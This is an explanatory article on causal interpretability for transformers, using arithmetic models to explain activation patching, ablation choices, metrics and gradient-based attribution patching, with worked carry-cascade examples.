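# Causal interpretability methods from arithmetic transformers and their use on natural-language models

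## What a causal experiment on a transformer is, and why arithmetic was a good place to run one

In causal interpretability, researchers change some of the numbers inside a neural network while it runs and measure how the output changes. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Anyone with access to the model can print the activations, but it is much harder to work out what each one does.

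Some of the most complete results come from small transformers that only add whole numbers. Researchers have written down step-by-step algorithms for these models and checked, part by part, whether the network carries them out. Language models differ from these adders in almost every respect that made the checks possible, so it is an open question how much of the method works on them.

### From "3+5=" to "8"

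A language model takes a text and predicts what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). In a small arithmetic model, the text "3+5=" makes four tokens: "3", "+", "5" and "=". Longer numbers are split less predictably. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) tested existing language models on arithmetic questions, mostly with numbers up to 300, because the tokenizer splits larger ones into several tokens.

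The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then reads the current vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each token has its own stream, so an input of four tokens has four.

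A layer has two kinds of parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads are the only parts that can move information from one token's position to another. Quirke and Barez (2023) use this fact in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* to work out where each step of an addition must take place. A head working at "=", for example, can read the streams above "3" and "5" and add information from them to the stream above "=". In the models discussed here, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so nothing above "3" can depend on the 5. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, and can combine the information that the heads have moved there. If heads have put a 3 and a 5 into the stream above "=", an MLP layer there can turn the pair into something that stands for 8.

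After the last layer, the model converts the stream above "=" into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed function, softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. In a well-trained adder, "8" has the highest probability. This process, next-token prediction, produces one token at a time. For a longer answer, the program appends each new token to the text and runs the model again, so a model that writes one digit per token answers "55+67=" with "1", then "2", then "2".

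Because every part of the model only adds to the stream, the final logits are a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. A researcher can read off how much a given head directly added to the score for "8", but not its indirect effects. A head that fetches the 5 may add nothing directly to that score and still be indispensable, because a later MLP layer depends on the 5.

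### Observing and intervening

Suppose a researcher suspects that some activation at the "=" token holds the sum of the two digits. The usual first step is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to predict the sum from the activation. If the probe gets the sum right on new questions, the activation contains the sum, but the model may not use it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a probe can read a value inside a network that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. The example is small enough to check by hand. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit holds i+j, another holds i+j+k, and the last holds k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the unit with the full sum affects the output. A probe on the first unit reads i+j without error, but overwriting that unit with any number leaves the answer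 unchanged. The network therefore doesn't get its answer by adding i and j first and then k, as the probe result might suggest.

The same gap appears in trained models. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked for where it stored the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. They could read that information with probes at nearly every location they tried, but when they intervened, they found only a few locations where it affected the answer in the predicted way. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, give two reasons to expect such results: a representation may contain information by coincidence, and it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned.

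Looking at where heads read from has a similar limit. Quirke and Barez plotted the attention of a one-layer model on five-digit addition and saw three heads stepping through the pairs of digits from left to right. The plot showed which digits each head read, but not what the head calculated. To find out, they used ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its mean, or to its value on another input. They used the mean. On questions that need only the plain sum of two digits, ablating the third head raised the loss (a measure of error) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence that the third head handles the plain sum.

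Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. For example, the researcher runs the model on "3+5=" and stores its activations, then runs it on "3+4=", where the answer is 7, overwrites one activation with the stored one from the same position in the first run, and lets the computation continue. If the probability of "8" rises relative to that of "7", the overwritten activation carries information that the answer depends on. That information could be the digit 5 or the finished sum, since both differ between the two prompts, and much of the skill in these experiments lies in choosing pairs of prompts that separate such possibilities. Patching has a clear advantage over setting a component to zero, because it inserts a value that the model really produces. Later layers may never receive a zero there in normal operation, and that alone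 could be enough to damage the output.

An experimenter can run a network twice on the same input with one thing changed, which is possible in few other sciences. Vig and colleagues compare this with a drug trial, in which nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Geiger and colleagues add that the experimenter can observe everything inside a network, so the usual problems of causal inference with unobserved variables do not arise. It is still difficult to find a much simpler description of the network that is true of it.

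A component is any part of the model that a researcher can change on its own, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a direction in activation space. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. For "3+5=", it might be two heads that retrieve the digits and the MLP layer that combines them. The choice of component matters because "this head carries the 5" and "one direction in this head's output carries the 5" are different claims that need different experiments. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal interpretability, argues that studies often leave their causal units undefined and evaluate them ad hoc, which makes results hard to compare.

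### What arithmetic offers

A patch that changes the answer shows that a component matters. To show what the component computes, the researcher also has to predict what the new answer should be, which is much easier in arithmetic. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, so that 1, 2 and 3 give 6. The hypothesis is that some location in the network holds the sum of the first two numbers. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activation at that location, and inserts it into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4+5+3, which is 12. Any other number would be evidence against it. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is a patch meant to swap the value of one intermediate variable, and the researcher checks the result against the output calculated from the proposed algorithm.

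For most tasks no such prediction is available. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) make this their main argument for arithmetic in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. When nobody knows the correct algorithm, there is little to check a proposed circuit against, so it is hard to tell whether the circuit is genuine or only looks plausible. With addition, researchers can compute the correct output for any input. They also know in advance that long chains of carries are the difficult part, so they can test the cases most likely to show that an explanation is wrong.

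Arithmetic questions are easy to generate, and five-digit addition alone has 10 billion of them. Quirke and colleagues gave their models of about 10 million parameters fresh questions at every training step. They conclude that a model this accurate must be computing its answers, since it could not have memorised them. A small set of questions is useful too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12. That task has only 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113), so they could train a model on 30% of them and test it on all the rest.

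Paired inputs are also easy to align in arithmetic. "3+5=" and "3+4=" have the same length and differ in one place, which is rarely true of two English sentences. For their work on BERT, Geiger and colleagues used a data set of template sentences, padded with empty tokens so that each word always stood in the same position. The answer to a sum is also only one or a few tokens long, and the experimenter knows exactly where to measure it. In Nanda and colleagues' model, the answer is a single token, which they read from the output at the "=" position.

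Finally, a candidate algorithm for addition fits on a page, though the model may not use the one people learn at school. The school method starts with the units and carries leftwards, but a transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the highest digit first, so Quirke and Barez rule the school method out for their model. Nanda and colleagues found a stranger procedure, which treats addition as rotation around a circle. Knowing which function a network computes makes wrong guesses about its algorithm easy to catch, even though it does not reveal the algorithm.

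### Language came first

Researchers largely developed these methods on language and later applied them to arithmetic. Vig and colleagues point to two predecessors. In 2018, Giulianelli and others altered the internal states of a recurrent language model, an older design than the transformer, and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement. In 2020, Elazar and others removed linguistic information from a transformer's activations to see how this affected its predictions.

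Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In their medical example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their health. The aspirin is the intermediate variable. In a language model, the treatment is an edit to the text, and the intermediate variable is a neuron or attention head. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. The researchers then left "nurse" in the text and set chosen neurons to the values they would have had with "man". This is activation patching, though they didn't call it that. They did the same with attention heads, using a separate set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.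 On those sentences, changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144.

The interchange intervention was also developed on language. Geiger had used it in 2020, with other colleagues, on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the adding network of 2021 illustrated the method before the main experiment on BERT. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then applied mediation analysis to factual recall. They prompted a larger GPT-2 model with text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored single internal states to their clean values. Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle-layer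 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points.

Researchers studying arithmetic then adopted these tools. Stolfo and colleagues credit their framework to Vig and Meng, and Quirke and colleagues list activation patching among the standard methods they apply. In return, the arithmetic work showed how to check a complete algorithm against a known function. Meng and colleagues had found where a model retrieves a fact but could only hypothesize about how. Geiger and colleagues came closer, because an explicit algorithm had produced the labels in their data set, but they tested its intermediate variables one at a time, and each match held for only part of the examples. Nanda and colleagues wrote down every step from the input tokens to the logits, replaced parts of the model with the algorithm's formulas, and found that the model performed as well as before or slightly better.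 Few of the arithmetic accounts are this complete. Quirke and Barez, for instance, acknowledged that they had no experimental proof of how their MLP layer combined the results of the heads.

To study a small adder, a researcher first writes down a candidate algorithm and builds pairs of inputs that would distinguish it from its rivals, then searches for the components that change the answer, and finally tests whether those components carry out the algorithm's steps. Other settings each lack something that makes this work easier in a small adder. Sums inside a large pretrained model still have a computable answer, but the model does many things besides adding. A prompt like the one about the Space Needle has one correct next word, but usually no known algorithm for producing it. A text of many tokens has no single place to measure, and style has no correct answer to measure against.

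## Writing down a candidate algorithm and building paired inputs

Writing a candidate algorithm starts with stating the task exactly. For three-digit addition, the input is two three-digit numbers, with one token per digit. The output is always four digits, with a leading zero if the total is below 1,000. Without that zero, the first answer token would stand for hundreds in 999 and thousands in 1003. Because the models write the highest digit first, their first answer token can depend on every column of the question.

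The researcher then lists the intermediate variables that a solution could use. Any correct method needs the equivalent of the digit sum in each column and of the carry arriving from the right. Methods differ in the other variables they compute. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) divides addition into four steps: add the digits in each column, decide whether each sum reaches 10, decide which columns receive a carried one, and add it. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) gives a column that sums to exactly 9 its own value, because whether it carries depends on the columns to its right.

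### Digit sums, uncertain carries and resolved carries

Let a and b be the two digits in a column. Quirke and colleagues' algorithm uses three sub-tasks, written here with 0, 1 and U (uncertain) in place of their labels:

- **SA**, simple addition: SA = (a + b) mod 10, the last digit of the column's own sum.
- **ST**, sum type: ST = 1 if a + b is 10 or more, U if a + b is 9, and 0 if a + b is 8 or less.
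- **SV**, sum validation, the resolved carry: SV = 1 if ST = 1, or if ST = U and the next column to the right has SV = 1. Otherwise SV = 0.

Each answer digit is (SA + the SV of the column to its right) mod 10. The extra digit at the front is the SV of the highest column. No carry enters the units column, so a U there resolves to 0.

For 555+448, the calculation is:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
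|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5+4 | 5+4 | 5+8 |
| SA | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| ST | U | U | 1 |
| SV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 9+1 gives 0 | 9+1 gives 0 | 3 |

The hundreds column has SV = 1, so the leading digit is 1 and the answer is 1003. The units column produces a carry and two uncertain columns pass it on, which is called a carry cascade. A model can find the ST of each column using only that column's two digits, so it can process the columns in any order. Only SV has to be computed from right to left, and the model has to finish computing it before writing the first answer digit.

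This question also separates the algorithm from simpler ones. If a model passed on only the carries that a column produces by itself, the tens column would receive the carry from 5+8 but pass nothing on, and the answer would be 0903. If a carry could cross one column that sums to 9 but not two, it would stop at the hundreds, and the answer would be 0003. All three rules give 0579 for 123+456, so questions like that one, with no carries, can't show which rule the model follows.

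### Changing one variable at a time

The next step is to build pairs of questions around a chosen variable. Keeping 555 as the first number and changing one digit of the second gives several useful pairs. The ST and SV columns list hundreds, tens and units in that order.

| Second number | Answer | ST | SV | Change from 555+448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 1003 | U U 1 | 1 1 1 | None |
| 444 | 0999 | U U U | 0 0 0 | The whole cascade disappears |
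| 447 | 1002 | U U 1 | 1 1 1 | Only the units digit sum changes |
| 438 | 0993 | U 0 1 | 0 0 1 | The cascade stops at the tens |
| 458 | 1013 | U 1 1 | 1 1 1 | The tens column carries by itself |

Changing 448 to 444 alters one token and all four answer digits, which makes it a sensitive test of the carry. But it also changes the input digit from 8 to 4 and SA in the units column from 3 to 9. If a patch between these two runs changes the answer, the patched activation could hold the carry, the digit itself or the digit sum.

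Changing 448 to 447 provides a matched control because it alters the same token at the same position but leaves every carry unchanged. If an activation holds only the carry, patching it between these two runs should therefore make no difference. If it holds the units digit, patching it should change the last answer digit from 3 to 2. Both correct answers start with 1, so if the patch changes that digit, something else is wrong.

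The algorithm also gives a more specific prediction for the first pair, of the kind that causal tests of the carry depend on. If a patch removed the carry from the units column of 555+448 but left that column's digit sum unchanged, the answer would be 0993. This is not the answer to 555+448 or 555+444, so it would be hard to explain as the patch copying over the other question's answer.

The control could be improved by matching the size of the digit change. Going from 8 to 4 changes the digit by four, while going from 8 to 7 changes it by one, and the larger change might have a larger effect for reasons unrelated to carrying. The pair 445 and 444 toggles the cascade with a change of one (1000 to 0999), and 446 and 445 differ by one without toggling it (1001 to 1000). Patching each pair in both directions also prevents the no-carry question from always being the source. Some questions don't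 allow such a control because only one digit produces a carry. With a 1 in the first number, for example, only 9 produces a carry, whereas with a 5, any digit from 5 to 9 does.

Some variables can't be fully separated by choosing inputs. SA and ST both come from the same column sum, which runs from 0 to 18. Sums of 3 and 13 have the same last digit, so changing 555+448 to 551+442 keeps the 3 in the units column and removes the carry, but changes two tokens. However, 9 is the only possible sum that ends in 9, so a column is uncertain exactly when its SA is 9. The researcher has to tell these two variables apart by their effects: SA should affect only the answer digit in its own column, and ST only the digits to its left.

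Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, show how much matching can matter. They trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, where the carry into a column can be as high as 30. The correct digit depends on that carry and on the column sum, which is the total of the digit products in that column. They therefore paired each question with one that had a different carry and the closest available column sum, which matched exactly in 90–96% of cases. In one test, patching between matched questions produced the digit implied by the new carry 85–95% of the time. Patching in the average activation of an unmatched group produced it about 10% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of matching, because the second condition also replaced an individual activation with an average.

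When both questions in a pair have the same column sum, patching also can't show whether the activation holds the carry alone or the carry already added to that sum, because the answer digit would be the same either way. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs with column sums differing modulo 10 would distinguish the two. They also note that changing the carry by exactly 10 tests nothing, because the answer digit stays the same.

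*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), builds half of its two-digit addition pairs to test the carry and draws the other half at random. In one constructed pair, 17+75=92 and 11+71=82, the addends have the same tens digits but only the first question carries. Swapping the carry should change the answer in only half of the random pairs, so a method that did nothing would look right on the rest. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out the crucial cases altogether. They also discard any pair in which the model gets either question wrong, because a patch between two failed calculations is hard to interpret.

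Their written definition sets the carry to 1 if the units sum is greater than 10, but a sum of exactly 10 also carries. For 15+25, this algorithm would predict 30 instead of 40. Running the candidate as a short program on every possible question, or on a large sample, catches errors like this before they lead to puzzling results. Such checks are easy for addition, but no program can confirm that two texts differ only in style.

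### Why rare cases need extra weight

Random addition questions almost never contain long carry cascades. A column of random digits sums to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. In five-digit addition, a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the other four therefore has probability 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 45 in a million. A model could fail all of these questions and still score above 99.99% on a random test.

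The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez was right about 99% of the time, but that average hid errors on a particular kind of sum. The model could add 45 and 55, where the carry crosses one column whose digits sum to 9, but was unreliable on 445+555, where the carry crosses two. Their account of the algorithm explains why. To produce a middle digit of the answer, the model combines that column's digit sum with information from the two columns to its right. If a carry has to cross both of those columns, it began further right, in a column the model doesn't use for that digit.

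The error rate fits this explanation well. In a random five-digit question, a carry that must cross two columns whose digits sum to 9 can start in any of three places, which gives a total probability of 3 × 0.45 × 0.1², or 1.35%. Quirke and colleagues later listed a one-layer model that made 12,621 errors per million questions, or 1.26%. This match doesn't prove that the model failed on the predicted questions, but a rule that handled longer cascades would have predicted far fewer errors.

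The remedy is enrichment, or deliberately adding rare cases to the data. To construct a full cascade in three-digit addition, the researcher picks a units pair that sums to at least 10 (there are 45) and pairs that sum to 9 for the tens and hundreds (10 each). This gives 4,500 full cascades among the million possible questions, enough for separate training and test sets. Satariyan and colleagues similarly skewed their multiplication training data so that every number of carrying columns from zero to seven was well represented.

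Quirke and colleagues trained their later models on data enriched with extra hard examples, and 13 of the 15 two-layer models that learned only addition made fewer than 10 errors per million questions. Enrichment alone doesn't explain this accuracy, because Quirke and Barez had already enriched the one-layer model's training data and it still failed on cascades. In one appendix, Quirke and colleagues attribute lower loss to the extra examples. But in another, they report that more hard examples only made training faster, and that the smallest design to reduce the loss significantly had two layers with three heads each. Most likely, a model needs both enough examples to learn the rare case and enough layers to compute it.

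Enrichment is at least as important for testing. An ablation that destroys only the cascade would barely affect accuracy on random questions, and the researcher would conclude that the component did nothing. Researchers should also report results by type of question, because the average over an enriched set depends on how many hard cases they included. Kruthoff sorted three-digit questions with totals below 1,000 into five classes: no carries, a carry from the tens alone, a carry from the units alone, carries from both, and a carry from the units that passes through tens digits summing to 9. In the last two classes, the tens and the hundreds both receive a carry, but only the last class needs a cascade.

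Cascade length has to be measured separately from the number of carries, because a question can have many carries and no long cascade. Quirke and colleagues rank ten-digit questions by difficulty and put the frequency of the hardest class at about 3 in 10,000. That is the probability that the digits in every column sum to at least 10 without an incoming carry (0.45¹⁰), in which case no column's carry depends on another column. A carry that crosses nine columns whose digits sum to 9 has a probability of about one in two billion. A random sample might therefore contain many questions from the class ranked hardest and no long cascade.

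### Where the candidate comes from

Quirke and colleagues arrived at the algorithm built from SA, ST and SV by inspecting trained models, after abandoning two earlier ideas. The first kept the sub-tasks of the one-layer account and assumed that the two-layer model performed them more accurately. They dropped it because too few components seemed to be active before the first answer digit. The second was that the model stored each column's sum as a single value from 0 to 18 and worked out every answer digit early. They dropped this one because experiments showed that the model still calculated its digit sums later, one answer digit at a time.

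They fitted the third version of the algorithm to their observations. The model used five attention heads and five MLP layers to produce the first answer digit, so the algorithm could use no more than that for this digit. Ablating one particular head damaged the predictions of four answer digits, so they assigned that head a calculation on which all four depended.

This is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but it makes the evidence partly circular, because an algorithm that researchers adjust to match a set of ablations will match them whether or not it is right. The researchers also had some choice of algorithm. The activations of certain heads could be read as having two states or three, and Quirke and colleagues say that slightly different pseudocode would work with either reading.

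*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) starts instead from the way people add, asserts that a transformer uses the corresponding sub-tasks, and then uses visualisations to validate them. A candidate algorithm that comes from outside the model isn't fitted to the model's own data. However, the school method may include steps that the network doesn't take, and a picture of which digits a head reads is weak evidence that the network takes them.

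A candidate algorithm needs tests that it could fail and that played no part in shaping it. Quirke and Barez wrote more than 100 test questions by hand, including cascades such as 81818+18182, and kept them out of training. This rules out memorised answers, but the testing would still be circular if the researchers had consulted the same questions while devising the algorithm. The model's failure on cascades is better evidence for their account, because they predicted it from their analysis and then found it by experiment. It is safer to explore with one set of input pairs, write the algorithm down, and then generate new pairs to test it.

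A candidate algorithm can also be tested on new models. Quirke and colleagues found their sub-tasks in all fifteen two-layer addition models they searched, which handled between 5 and 15 digits and varied in random seed and optimiser. This is strong evidence that the algorithm isn't specific to one training run. But their tests were written for these particular sub-tasks, so they would be more likely to confirm the algorithm than to reveal a different one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes this problem, claiming to have found "the" circuit without testing alternatives, in a checklist of common errors.

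The choices researchers make when analysing a test can also change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this effect in a small language model that had to name the person who receives something in a sentence. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, taking every option from published work, and obtained 7,561 circuits. The most common conclusion, supported by 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common, supported by 28%, placed it in late layers. One model and one language task cannot show that conclusions about adders are equally unstable, but the result is a good reason to fix the analysis plan and the thresholds for success before running the decisive experiment, as Mahale did. For the carry, this means deciding in advance which pairs to use, which answer digit to measure, and how often a patch must produce the predicted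 digit for the algorithm to pass.

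## Finding the components that change the answer

Researchers can use these pairs of questions to look for the parts of the network that make the answer to 555+448 start with 1 and the answer to 555+444 start with 0. The basic method patches one component at a time. Faster methods estimate the effects of thousands of patches from a few runs, but are somewhat less accurate.

### Three runs and a normalised effect

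Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean input, 555+448, and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted input, 555+444, and record the output.
3. Run the model on 555+444 again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in step 1. Let the later layers compute as usual.

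The measure here is the logit difference at the first answer digit, which is the score for "1" minus the score for "0". Suppose it is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Then:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75

The patch closed three-quarters of the gap between the two runs, so its effect is 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative effect means the component's clean activation pushed the model further from the clean answer. The effects of different components need not add up to 1. For example, if a head passes the carry to an MLP layer, patching either of them might have an effect of 0.75.

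The researcher repeats the third run for every component and averages the results over many pairs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before moving to heads, MLP layers and connections.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates the coarse stage with indirect object identification, now a standard test for these methods. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". In the early layers of the smallest GPT-2, patching the residual stream restores the clean answer only at the second mention of the giver's name. After layers 7 and 8, it does so only at the final token. The information has moved, but the experiment doesn't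 show whether the model moved the name itself or only a signal that the name appeared twice.

### Patching in the opposite direction

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric and use logical AND and OR to explain the difference.

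Carry cascades can produce the AND case. For example, the clean question could be 555+448=1003 and the corrupted one 555+434=0989. Suppose one component holds the carry from the units and another holds the fact that the tens digits sum to 9. The answer starts with 1 only if both are present, and the corrupted question has neither. Restoring only one doesn't bring back the leading 1, so denoising misses both components, but noising finds them because removing either one from the clean run changes the leading 1.

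In the OR case, two components are redundant because either can supply the carry. Noising only one therefore changes little, but denoising either one restores the answer.

Denoising also tends to pick out late components, whose clean activations already contain the results of earlier steps. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted input is random words, denoising the neuron restores "Prize" but denoising the head alone does not. Noising reveals the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Someone who ran only the denoising test might conclude that the circuit is a single neuron.

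### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation also needs a replacement value, and each choice removes different information.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything, including information that is the same for every input |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of inputs | Whatever varies within that set |
| Resample | The component's value on another input, usually the corrupted one | Whatever differs between the two inputs |

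Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation method can decide which connections belong to a circuit, even when the algorithm is known exactly. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, which the program needs, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones from another input, so the output doesn't change and the connection is left out.

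Resampling also inserts information from the other input. Miller and colleagues tested this on a task where a model had to name an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model reduced accuracy to 0%, because every replacement came from an athlete in a different sport.

Mean ablation has its own problem, since the average of "carry" and "no carry" may be a state that the model never produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection but uses mean ablation anyway, partly because patching within pairs cannot detect an essential component that has the same activation on both inputs. For example, patching between 555+448 and 555+444 would miss a head that reads the tens digits, because the cascade depends on those digits but they are the same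 in both questions. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend using pairs with narrow differences to explore, and a wide range of inputs that varies every part of the hypothesis to confirm a circuit.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes no difference to the result of an ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the prompt's examples lead the model to add one to each ordinary sum. Ablating a group of heads reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary sums to 100%. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, means or values specific to each question gave the same result.

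Researchers can also corrupt the input by adding random noise to its embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did for factual recall. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar token, such as another landmark. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times higher than swapping did. For addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, swapping gave a result up to four times sharper. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, because noise creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. On the task with John and Mary, for example, certain heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but under noise they put 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names.

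### Choosing a metric for one token

Both guides to patching recommend using the logit difference. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the logit difference depends little on what the other components do. Its effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting logit difference. With only two candidate tokens, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 moves the probability of the first token from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 moves it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The subtraction also cancels the contributions of components that raise both candidates equally, such as a head that raises the logits of all digits equally when both candidates are digits.

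Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer. Zhang and Nanda showed this on indirect object identification, where two attention heads are known to reduce the score of the correct name. In the corrupted run, that name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of their detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean effect. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

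Stolfo and colleagues measured arithmetic effects partly by dividing the change in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda found that the corrupted-run probability was usually tiny, so dividing by it greatly exaggerated the differences between layers.

The logit difference can mislead too, because it also rises when the wrong answer's score falls. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that "1" and "0" receive equal scores. The logit difference moves from −2.0 to 0, which gives a normalised effect of 0.33 even though the patch supplied no information about the carry. Researchers can catch this by checking each token's score separately.

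The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole output distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)) over every token t in the vocabulary. P comes from the clean run, and the patching effect is how much the divergence falls when Q changes from the corrupted run's output to the patched run's. This measure doesn't require the researcher to choose two candidate tokens, and it can detect harmful components, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

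Accuracy is a poor metric for exploration because it misses effects too small to change the model's answer. In the worked example, a component with a normalised effect of 0.3 would move the logit difference from −2.0 to −0.2, but "0" would still have the higher logit, so accuracy would not change. Accuracy is more useful for confirming a finished circuit, where the aim is to check that the model still answers correctly.

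### Patching one connection

Path patching changes what a component sends to one receiver, whereas ordinary patching changes what it sends to every later part of the model. Researchers can isolate one connection because each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. To test the connection from head A to MLP layer B, they replace A's term in the sum that B receives and leave A's output unchanged everywhere else. B then computes a new output, and the later layers run as usual.

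Suppose patching shows that components A and B both matter for the leading digit. A might send the digits to B, which then raises the score for "1", or A might raise that score directly while B reads A's output and only strengthens or weakens the effect. Ordinary patching can give the same results in both cases. Patching only the direct connection from A to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only in the second case.

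Papers use the term "path patching" differently. Wang and others, who found the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in 2022, treated only attention heads as components, so what they called a direct path between two heads included any processing by the MLP layers in between. Other methods isolate whole chains of connections from input to output. Miller and colleagues consider this often impractical because the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers.

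The smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLP layers, input and output (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Testing each one separately takes 32,491 patched runs for every pair of inputs.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. A backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the metric M with respect to every activation, which is the rate at which M changes as each number in that activation changes. For an activation a, the estimated effect of a clean-to-corrupted patch is:

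estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken on the corrupted run

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If a patch would change two numbers by 0.5 and −1, and their gradients are 4 and 0.5, the estimate is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component at once. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than actually patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest-scoring components with real patches.

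The estimate is a linear approximation of the model around one point. Nanda found that it works reasonably well for small changes, such as those to a single head's output, and badly for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. In the version that Hanna and colleagues describe, the gradient comes from the clean run, which is a problem when the output has levelled off. For example, suppose a toy model's metric is M = min(a, 1), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. If a is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting a lowers M from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is 0 and the method discards an essential connection. Taking the gradient at a = 0 instead gives an estimate of 1 × 2 = 2, twice the true effect.

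EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂(input of v), summed over k = 1 to m

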